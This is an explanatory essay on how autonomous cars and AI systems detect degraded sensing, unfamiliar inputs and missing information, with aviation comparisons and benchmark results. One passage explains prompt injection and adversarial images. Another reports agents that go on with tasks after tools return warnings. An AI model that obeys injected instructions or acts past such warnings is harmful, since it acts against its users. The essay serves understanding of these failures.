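Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long argued that cameras are enough. In 2019 he called lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, "a fool's errand". Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that in October 2026 Musk said darkness is little obstacle to cameras if the AI is "doing the photon count".

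According to NHTSA's closing report, Tesla in April 2025 described its "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminated the degradation caused by glare. The phrase seems to mean that the software works from the camera's raw light readings instead of a finished picture. Ordinary image processing compresses very bright and very dark areas and can discard detail that the sensor recorded.

The argument is reasonable up to a point. People drive by sight, and lane markings, signs and brake lights are made for people to see. Raw camera readings could well help with glare or darkness. But they cannot recover light that fog, dust or a dirty lens has blocked, or create contrast between two surfaces that reflect almost the same amount of light.

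Adding lidar would not solve every problem either. Darkness hardly affects it because it supplies its own light, but fog scatters its laser pulses on the way out and back. Radar works in fog but gives a coarser picture. Combining sensors lets a car compare them, so if radar detects a vehicle where the camera shows an empty road, the disagreement serves as a warning. Tesla's detector has no second type of sensor to compare with its cameras.

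Waymo, which runs the largest rival robotaxi service in the United States, uses 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on its sixth-generation cars. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that camera-only systems stop getting safer too early, however much data they learn from. Both men are defending their own companies' designs. NHTSA's findings support Dolgov's concern about detecting degradation, but they do not compare the two designs. A car with more sensors can still fail to understand what it senses.

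### Limits from outside the car

Tesla does not leave every decision to its cars. Its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, used to stop at 10 p.m., and on 3 October 2026 Musk announced that they would run until 11. Explaining why they did not run all night, he said, "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark."

A car's own detection would probably not help in this case. A grey animal on grey tarmac is nearly invisible to the cameras, so the road may look clear to them, and a system that has missed the animal has nothing to report. The company can learn about the weakness from tests, near misses and complaints, and then restrict every car in the fleet at once.

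A closing time is a crude way to do this. In early October the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 p.m., so the cars still drive in the dark for almost four hours, and a kitten is no easier to see at 10:30 than at midnight. The limit reduces journeys in the dark but does not keep the cars out of conditions they cannot sense. It may also reflect considerations that Musk did not mention. A limit based on measured light would match his explanation better, such as the British specification's definition of night as less than 1 lux.

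Regulators also disagree about which animals count as road users, and manufacturers need to know which ones their cars must be shown to detect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' session reports, an animal-welfare group asked in May 2026 for the UN rules to define animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether the definition would require cars to respond to insects, and they agreed to discuss it again.

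Waymo paused its service across the San Francisco Bay Area from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026). The company cited official safety advice and forecasts of severe rain and unusually high tides, with the tides due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday. The city's mayor had asked everyone to avoid unnecessary travel, so the pause was partly a decision that a cautious human driver would also have made.

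Floods show why better sensors may not be enough. A camera or lidar can detect water on a road but may not be able to measure its depth. The water could also rise after a car enters a passable street, and by the time the sensors detect the danger, the car may have no safe place to stop.

Waymo's cars respond to weather by themselves. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes heated, self-cleaning sensors and software that slows the car when the road becomes slippery. Each car also measures the weather and shares its readings with the rest of the fleet in the city, as pilots report bad weather to those behind them. Waymo says it has clear guidelines on when its cars will operate in local conditions, but the post gives no figures, so an outsider cannot check whether a particular car is within the guidelines. Anyone with an airport weather report can make that check for a VFR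 flight.

Earlier that November, California temporarily barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered an active construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were forming a blockade. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Khastgir's taxonomy classes road works as scenery and police vehicles as dynamic elements, not as weather. A car can therefore have trouble at the limits of its operating conditions on a clear day, and a rule based only on poor visibility would miss it.

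### Three ways to trigger a stop

A car that detects when its own sensing has degraded is in the position of a pilot in flight. It has the most local and recent information, and can respond to a patch of fog that no weather station reports. But it has to judge the conditions with the same sensors they impair, and may have only seconds to act. Tesla's nine crashes were failures at this stage.

A forecast is like a pre-flight weather check. It comes from independent instruments and lets a company keep its cars parked, so they don't have to find a safe way out of bad weather. But it is too coarse to predict a dust cloud on one stretch of road, and stopping a whole fleet is expensive if the storm turns out to be mild. Some hazards are more predictable than weather. Astronomical tables give the sun's position and maps give each road's direction, so a company could work out in advance when a low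 sun will shine straight into its cars' cameras and send them another way.

An operator's decision is closest to an airline dispatcher refusing to release a flight, or to the stricter visibility limit that Island Express set for its pilots. The operator can act on a forecast, as Waymo did, or on what it has learned about its own cars, as Tesla did. But the operator has a financial incentive to keep the cars running. Tesla moved its closing time later while Musk was still describing the problem as unsolved.

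Airlines use all three, because pilots need to both check the forecast and look outside. This is harder with privately owned cars. Waymo could pause its Bay Area service with one announcement, but most of the 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's investigation have no dispatcher. Their owners decide before each trip whether the weather is fit for the software, usually without a published minimum to go by.

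## How does an AI system's sensing differ from sight, and can it detect its own failure?

An AI system can often detect that a sensor has stopped working. It is much worse at recognizing that a clear input differs from its training data, and on its own it has almost no way to detect a good forgery. A pilot can usually see fog arrive, but an AI model may be most wrong when its input looks normal.

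Researchers have several ways to measure how unusual an input is or how uncertain a model should be about its answer, but each depends on an assumption that tends to fail in the conditions where a system should stop. In tests published in 2026, AI agents also often carried out a task after receiving information that should have stopped them, much like the pilots who saw bad weather and flew on.

### Blocked, unfamiliar and forged inputs

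Fog, glare or dirt can block a sensor. Tesla's software sometimes failed to detect this, but a blocked sensor usually leaves some trace, such as a washed-out picture or a missing reading. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a tool that returns an error message or a document that arrives half empty. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander flown by software that had learned by trial and error. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. For changes in how the craft moved, the best detector involved a trade-off with delay, which matters because a lander near the ground has little time to react.

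An input can also be clear but unlike the data from which the model learned, which researchers call distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In a covariate shift, familiar things look different, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a category absent from the training data, so none of the model's possible answers is right. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label even a sharp photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, whereas a pilot who has never seen a hot-air balloon can still see that something is in the way.

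Attackers can forge inputs that are both clear and familiar. An adversarial image is a picture altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but the model's answer changes. The attack works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every number by 1/255 of its range, each in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by about 5.9. Random shifts of the same size would typically change it by only 0.015. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can calculate the most damaging direction for them too.

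In prompt injection, an attacker forges instructions to a language model by hiding them in a web page or email that an agent will read. The model receives the user's request and the page or email as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions as if they were the user's. The forged instructions can be ordinary, well-written English. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* cites attack success rates above 84 per cent on the Agent Security Bench benchmark.

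Unlike fog, which does not adapt to the instruments that measure it, an attacker can test inputs on copies of the model and the detector and use only those that get past both. A detector's success rate on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work against an attack.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score and raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors calculate the score from a model built for another job, such as sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

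The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. For each category *k*, the model computes a raw score *z*ₖ, called a logit. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If even the highest probability is low, the detector treats the input as unfamiliar. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12 and 4 produce the same probabilities as logits of 7 and −1, although the larger pair may reflect a much stronger match. The energy score keeps that information:

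*E* = −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed this score, compares two images, one familiar and one not. The model's highest probability was 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the unfamiliar one, which makes them almost impossible to tell apart by probability, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. In a comparison in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), however, energy separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well than the highest probability did.

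Other detectors use the model's features, the list of numbers *f* that it computes just before choosing an answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these are from the average features *μ*ₖ of the nearest category:

*D* = minₖ (*f* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*ₖ)

The matrix *S* describes how much the features of familiar inputs normally vary, so a deviation adds more to *D* in a direction where they hardly vary. With one feature, *D* is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest average.

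Researchers often compare detectors by setting each one's threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then counting how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. The table gives results from *Don't Replace, Complement*, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026). ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Source | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
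|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | Handwritten digits | 0.0% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 100 other categories | 37.3% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | Textures | 18.2% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | Similar objects from other categories | 60.9% |
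| *Don't Replace, Complement* | ImageNet | Very different images (average of three sets) | 31.5% |
| *Don't Replace, Complement* | ImageNet | Similar images (average of two sets) | 62.5% |
| *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | ImageNet | Images in ImageNet's own validation set that fall outside its categories | 64.4% |

Detectors can be almost perfect when unfamiliar images look nothing like the familiar ones, but they miss most of the unfamiliar images that look similar. The last figure in the table is the best result from eight image models, each tried with 21 detectors. The worst of the eight accepted 80.2 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

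Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not solve this, because training does not push a model to learn features that its task does not require. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unusual than a random familiar one, was 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and dogs share most of those features.

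The researchers then dropped the assumption that the unfamiliar images were unknown in advance, and trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, so the features did not contain the information needed to do it. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

Models that estimate their own uncertainty have a similar weakness. Engineers want a model's uncertainty to grow when inputs fall outside what it learned, and in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) shows this happening in a model fitted to part of a sine curve. But when he gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, its uncertainty was very low for some of the clothes and high for some of the digits.

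Published results may also overstate how well the detectors work. Many have settings that developers tune on examples of unfamiliar images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared detectors tuned on images from the same dataset as the test images with detectors tuned only on other datasets. With 100 categories of small photographs, one detector's AUROC fell from 94.5 to 74.7 per cent when it was tuned only on other datasets. A simple score that needed no tuning reached 80.8 per cent. The tuned detector had mostly learned to recognise one dataset. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset, which is common practice, did not inflate the results in this way.

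Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would not show whether a system is inside its operational design domain (ODD). *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* points out that a detector can flag inputs that differ from the training data without establishing whether the world still meets the conditions under which the system was judged safe. An unusual input may be harmless, while the take-off model described by Kaakai and colleagues could fail on inputs that looked normal because nobody had recorded the air temperature.

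### What an alert is worth

The value of an alert depends heavily on how often the system leaves its domain. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks lie outside the domain, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks outside the domain | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 tasks inside it | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 |

The detector raises 590 alerts, and only 95 of them, or 16 per cent, are real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 49 hours, including 41 spent on false alarms. The detector also misses five real cases.

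Catching more real cases would barely change this. A detector that caught all 100 would raise the share of alerts that are real only to 17 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent, but a detector with a stricter threshold for raising alerts usually misses more real cases.

The detector in the illustration is also much better at spotting similar images than those in the table above. At the same false-alarm rate, the best detector in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* would catch about 36 of the 100 cases, and only 7 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

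But if 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks lay outside the domain, 68 per cent of the original detector's alerts would be real. A forecast or other independent warning of trouble would make each alert more believable. A detector that performs well in a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs may give too many false alerts in ordinary use, where unfamiliar inputs are rarer.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

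A system can also judge its own answers instead of its inputs, and abstain when it is too uncertain. This works only if its confidence means something. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

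calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen using a separate set of examples. If the model is overconfident, a number above 1 brings its probabilities closer together. The order of the answers stays the same, so the model is no more accurate.

Calibration alone does not make a model good at abstaining when it should. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to identify which answers are wrong. To be useful for abstention, confidence must tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

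The risk-coverage curve measures how well a model's confidence identifies its errors. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong has a coverage of 100 per cent and a risk of 10 per cent. If it abstains from the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, and these include 70 of its errors, coverage falls to 80 per cent and risk to 30 in 800, or 3.75 per cent. Repeating the calculation at every confidence threshold produces the curve. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the risk would stay near 10 per cent however often the model abstained.

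An operator can choose a point on the curve much as a regulator chooses a visibility minimum, by deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for more use. But the curve holds only for questions like those in the test. After a distribution shift, the same threshold may allow far more errors, and the operator won't know until someone checks some of the answers.

### A guarantee, and how it breaks

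Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The usual version, called split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Collect *n* examples with known answers that the model did not learn from.
2. Score each example by how poorly the model's output fits the right answer. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer.
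3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number *k* as the threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and *α* is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new input, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, *k* is 90. The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which here is the assumption that the new case could equally well have been any of the 100. If so, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, and has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model produces larger sets, which are less useful. A system could act when the set holds one answer and ask for help when it holds several.

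Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If all 99 examples come from clear days and the new case comes from fog, the model will probably give the right answer a lower probability than usual. The new case is then more likely to rank high than low, so the threshold excludes the right answer too often.

Even a small technical change can make a language model's prediction sets less reliable. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, using a threshold to select a set of answers that should include the right one 90 per cent of the time. When they set the threshold under the same settings as the test, the sets contained the right answer 90.2 per cent of the time on average. When they changed only the numerical precision and the "temperature", which controls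 how strongly a model favours its likeliest answer, between setting the threshold and testing, the average fell to 63.9 per cent and the worst case to 50.8. An operator could cause such a failure by reducing a model's precision to save memory.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also describe a cautious remedy in which a threshold is calculated for every combination of settings and the highest is used. The guarantee then holds for each combination, but the sets are larger. This works only for changes that somebody has listed and tested in advance, which excludes any kind of fog that nobody has recorded.

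Detecting a shift in the data does not show how much it has harmed a model's predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer, fell by less than 1 per cent on some tasks and by more than 70 per cent on others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the measured size of the shift had almost no relation to the drop in coverage. On the worst-affected tasks, the models became more confident as their errors increased, which would make an abstention rule less likely to stop them.

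The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose that 95 per cent of a system's tasks come in clear conditions, where its sets contain the right answer 94 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent come in fog, where they contain it 14 per cent of the time. The overall figure is the promised 90 per cent, even though the sets usually miss the right answer in fog.

### Do language models notice what is missing?

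Language models may need to abstain for reasons that these formulas handle poorly, such as a missing fact or a false premise in the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one question, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but leaves out the dog's weight.

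The models abstained almost perfectly on some sets of questions but hardly at all on a medical one, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science. The models often made up the missing facts. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer.

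Sometimes the problem may lie more in acting on a warning than in sensing it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. The cause may be what training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training change that made models better at abstaining.

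Those models from 2025 are now well behind the best. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. One version of each question included the right answer among the options, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. The models could abstain in both versions.

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
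|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

When the right answer was removed, models abstained only about 5 percentage points more often on average. The change was statistically clear for two models, Astra and Fable 5.1. Overall abstention rates differed far more between models, so a high rate is weak evidence that a model can tell which questions it should not answer.

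The test is a little unfair to cautious models. A model that cannot identify the right answer also cannot detect whether it has been removed, so abstaining on both versions of the question is sensible. Wilcox and colleagues still count abstaining on the version that includes the answer as an error. Astra abstained most often, but when it chose an answer it was right 54 per cent of the time, against 26 to 38 per cent for the others. A language model wrote the questions from research papers, and no human expert checked them.

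Models that interpret images for robots also miss gaps in their instructions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. The models abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases when the object named in the instruction was not there, but in only 2.6 per cent when the instruction could refer to more than one object. More reasoning effort made the GPT-5.4 models abstain less often.

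### Agents that receive the warning and carry on

For an agent, abstaining too late can be as bad as not abstaining at all. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a user's flight and rebook on the next one. The agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat. By the time they reported the problem, the user had no flight.

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to go ahead. An agent scored on a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero, and one that acted at random could expect at most 25 per cent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent. On average, the models handled 80.6 per cent of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1 per cent of the altered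 ones.

The AI systems did best when they lacked a suitable tool, averaging 67 per cent, and worst when two sources contradicted each other, averaging 28 per cent. This fits the difference between blocked and unfamiliar inputs, because a missing tool is hard to overlook, but two conflicting documents can each look fine alone.

In some tasks, the warning appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74 per cent of the failures on those tasks, the agent went ahead after a tool had returned the warning, so better sensing would not have helped. The models were also no more likely to abstain when a task would change something than when it only asked for a report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may score higher, but the ability to do a task was almost unrelated to the ability to abstain from a flawed version of it.

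An agent can find gaps in its instructions harder to notice than warnings. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, first with full instructions and then with something vague or missing. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage its tools and context. With full instructions, 77 per cent of runs finished the task and nearly all kept to the rules. When the instructions left out the goal, 14 per cent finished. When they left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, 78 per cent finished and 5 per cent kept to the unstated restriction, but no run did both.

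An agent isn't to blame for breaking a rule it never received, but the result shows why "stop when information is missing" is hard to apply. A request without a goal is obviously incomplete, whereas one that leaves out a restriction still looks complete. Huang and colleagues estimated that if somebody fully answered every question the agents asked, success would rise by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing but by only 3 where the restriction was missing, mainly because the agents seldom asked about restrictions.

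Agents differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested agents on incomplete office tasks and gave them a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through the work, by which time an agent may have done things it cannot undo. In AM-Bench, the rate depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 27 per cent of runs in one harness and in 9 to 11 per cent in the other three. Developers may therefore be able to make agents ask more often by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

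An agent that asks often can still fail if it asks about the wrong things. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) cites a benchmark, HiL-Bench, on which leading models completed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to work out what to ask for.

### A sensor that bounds its own error

Satellite-navigation receivers in many aircraft already check themselves, using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) to warn the pilot when the displayed position might be too inaccurate for the current phase of flight.

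A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance from each satellite. It must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and the error of its own clock, so four satellites are enough to fix a position but not to check it. With a fifth, the receiver can find the position that best fits all five distances, then calculate how far each measured distance differs from the one that position implies. If the differences are too large, at least one signal must be wrong. With a sixth satellite, the receiver can usually identify the bad signal and ignore it.

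The alert threshold comes from statistics. If the measurements contain only normal random errors of typical size *σ*, the sum of the squared differences divided by *σ*² follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 4 degrees of freedom for *n* satellites. With six satellites, the threshold for a false-alarm probability *p* is −2 ln *p*, which is about 23 when *p* is one in 100,000. If *σ* is 5 metres, the receiver raises an alert when the square root of the sum of the squared differences exceeds 24 metres.

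A small fault could still fall below this threshold, so the receiver also calculates a **protection level**, a distance within which the true position should lie, except with a very small probability, even if one satellite has such a fault. The protection level depends on where the satellites are in the sky and how large the normal errors are. The receiver compares it with an **alert limit**, the largest acceptable error for the phase of flight. Typical alert limits are 2 nautical miles en route, 1 near an airport and 0.3 on a basic satellite approach. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the receiver warns the pilot that it cannot guarantee the position to within that limit, although the position may well be correct.

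The warning must also come within the **time to alert**, the longest permitted delay after the error becomes unacceptable. On a basic approach this is 10 seconds, during which an aircraft at 120 knots covers a third of a nautical mile. Because the satellites' orbits are known, a pilot can check before departure whether RAIM should be available on arrival.

A satellite navigation receiver can check itself because an equation links each satellite's distance to the aircraft's position, so an extra distance measurement tests the others. Most AI systems have no equivalent check; no equation links the contents of an inbox, for example, to the right decision about it. The basic form of RAIM, the receiver's self-check, assumes that only one satellite is faulty at a time, but AI models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing their answers is a less reliable test. An engineer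 can also compare a position error in metres with the width of a safe corridor, while it is often unclear what the alert limit would be for a badly judged email.

Conformal prediction probably comes closest to a protection level, since both attach a probability to a region that should contain the truth. But a protection level allows for a fault in one measurement. The conformal guarantee assumes that conditions have not changed since calibration, so it lapses without warning when they change. AI agents also have no set time-to-alert, the longest delay allowed between a fault and its warning, and a single step can send a payment or delete a file.

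Narrower tasks can have useful redundancy. A bookkeeping agent can compare its ledger with a bank statement it did not produce, and a mismatch shows that something is wrong even if the agent was confident in every entry.

RAIM can miss forged satellite signals. An attacker who imitates all the satellites consistently can make every distance fit the same false position, so the differences that RAIM checks will be small. Detecting this requires a source that the attacker does not control, such as an inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers and uses no radio signals.

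## Can a person take over when the machine stops?

A person can often take the controls within seconds, but understanding why the machine stopped takes longer. Handover rules tend to set a time for taking the controls, on the assumption that understanding will follow. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, as designed, when its airspeed readings became unreliable. In less than a minute, two qualified pilots lost control of an aircraft whose engines and flight controls worked normally.

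Visual flight rules offer little guidance on handover, because a lone pilot in cloud has nobody aboard who can take over. A controller can suggest a heading but cannot fly the aircraft. The idea of handover comes from automation, such as autopilots and level 3 cars, in which a machine does the work while a person stands by. A proposal that an AI system should "stop or hand over" when its sensing degrades therefore combines two different safeguards, which may not suit the same situations.

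### The hardest moments and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people make poor backups for machines. It mainly covers automatically controlled industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the rest, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong.

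Taking over requires manual skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the plant like a beginner, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Yet operating a plant that has just developed a fault takes more skill than operating one that is running normally.

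Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. In plants run by hand, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to immediately take over from an automatic system must make decisions with very little information.

Telling operators to keep watching does not solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings is a traditional remedy, but people can copy out numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

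The most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because its operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. But a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment, so it gives reasons why handovers fail but not how often.

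### Ten seconds on the motorway

Experiments on automated cars usually measure the time from the takeover request to the driver's first use of the controls. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over when nothing was urgent. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and tended to be slower if they had been reading. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers reacted sooner in urgent situations and later if they were holding a device such as a phone. These times do not show when drivers understood the traffic around them, because a driver in a hurry can turn the wheel before checking the next lane.

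The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum warning period for cars that drive themselves on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The original version was mainly for traffic jams, with a limit of 60 km/h in a single lane, as the Dutch vehicle authority explains in RDW's *ALKS*. The amended version allows 130 km/h and lane changes. Under that version, a handover works as follows:

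1. The car asks the driver to take over. If it knows about the reason in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before getting there. For bad weather, missing lane markings or another unexpected event, it asks as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car keeps driving, though it may slow down. It also cuts off any film or other entertainment on its own screens.
3. Within 4 seconds, the car makes the warning more insistent.
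4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car brings itself to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It may not begin this manoeuvre until at least 10 seconds after the first warning, unless it has a severe fault.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. A car that keeps its speed after entering unexpected fog could travel more than half a kilometre before stopping. To reduce this risk, the regulation requires the car to limit its speed to what its sensors can handle in the current conditions. This is close to a visibility minimum, although the car's own system has to assess the conditions.

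The automatic stop protects people if the driver is slow to respond. A car following this timetable would already have stopped by the time the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took over. The automatic stop protects less well against a driver who takes over too soon, because taking control cancels it.

The car also has to check throughout the journey that the driver is available. It must detect at least two signs of this in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it cannot, it warns the driver and begins a handover within 15 seconds. These signs can show that a driver is awake, but not that the driver has noticed, for example, a motorcycle in the next lane.

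### Air France 447

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, with 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight from flight recorders recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547.

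The A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and their readings fell and disagreed. The aircraft's computers detected the disagreement and disconnected the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control.

The computers also switched the flight controls from "normal law" to "alternate law". Normal law prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilots took over under a form of alternate law that had no stall protection, and the aircraft responded differently than they were used to when they moved the stick sideways.

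| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| Within seconds | The less experienced copilot takes the controls, corrects a roll to the right and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The airspeed display on the left becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
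| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone aboard |

The handover was excellent by the usual measure, takeover time, but the pilot then moved the stick almost from one side to the other to stop the roll and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled near 38,000 feet. BEA attributes the excessive first reaction to surprise, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Its investigators could only suggest why he kept raising the nose.

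BEA also simulated about the first 54 seconds without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and height would have changed little. The Illinois volunteers who learned to escape from cloud began by taking their hands off the wheel, and leaving the pitch alone would have helped here too.

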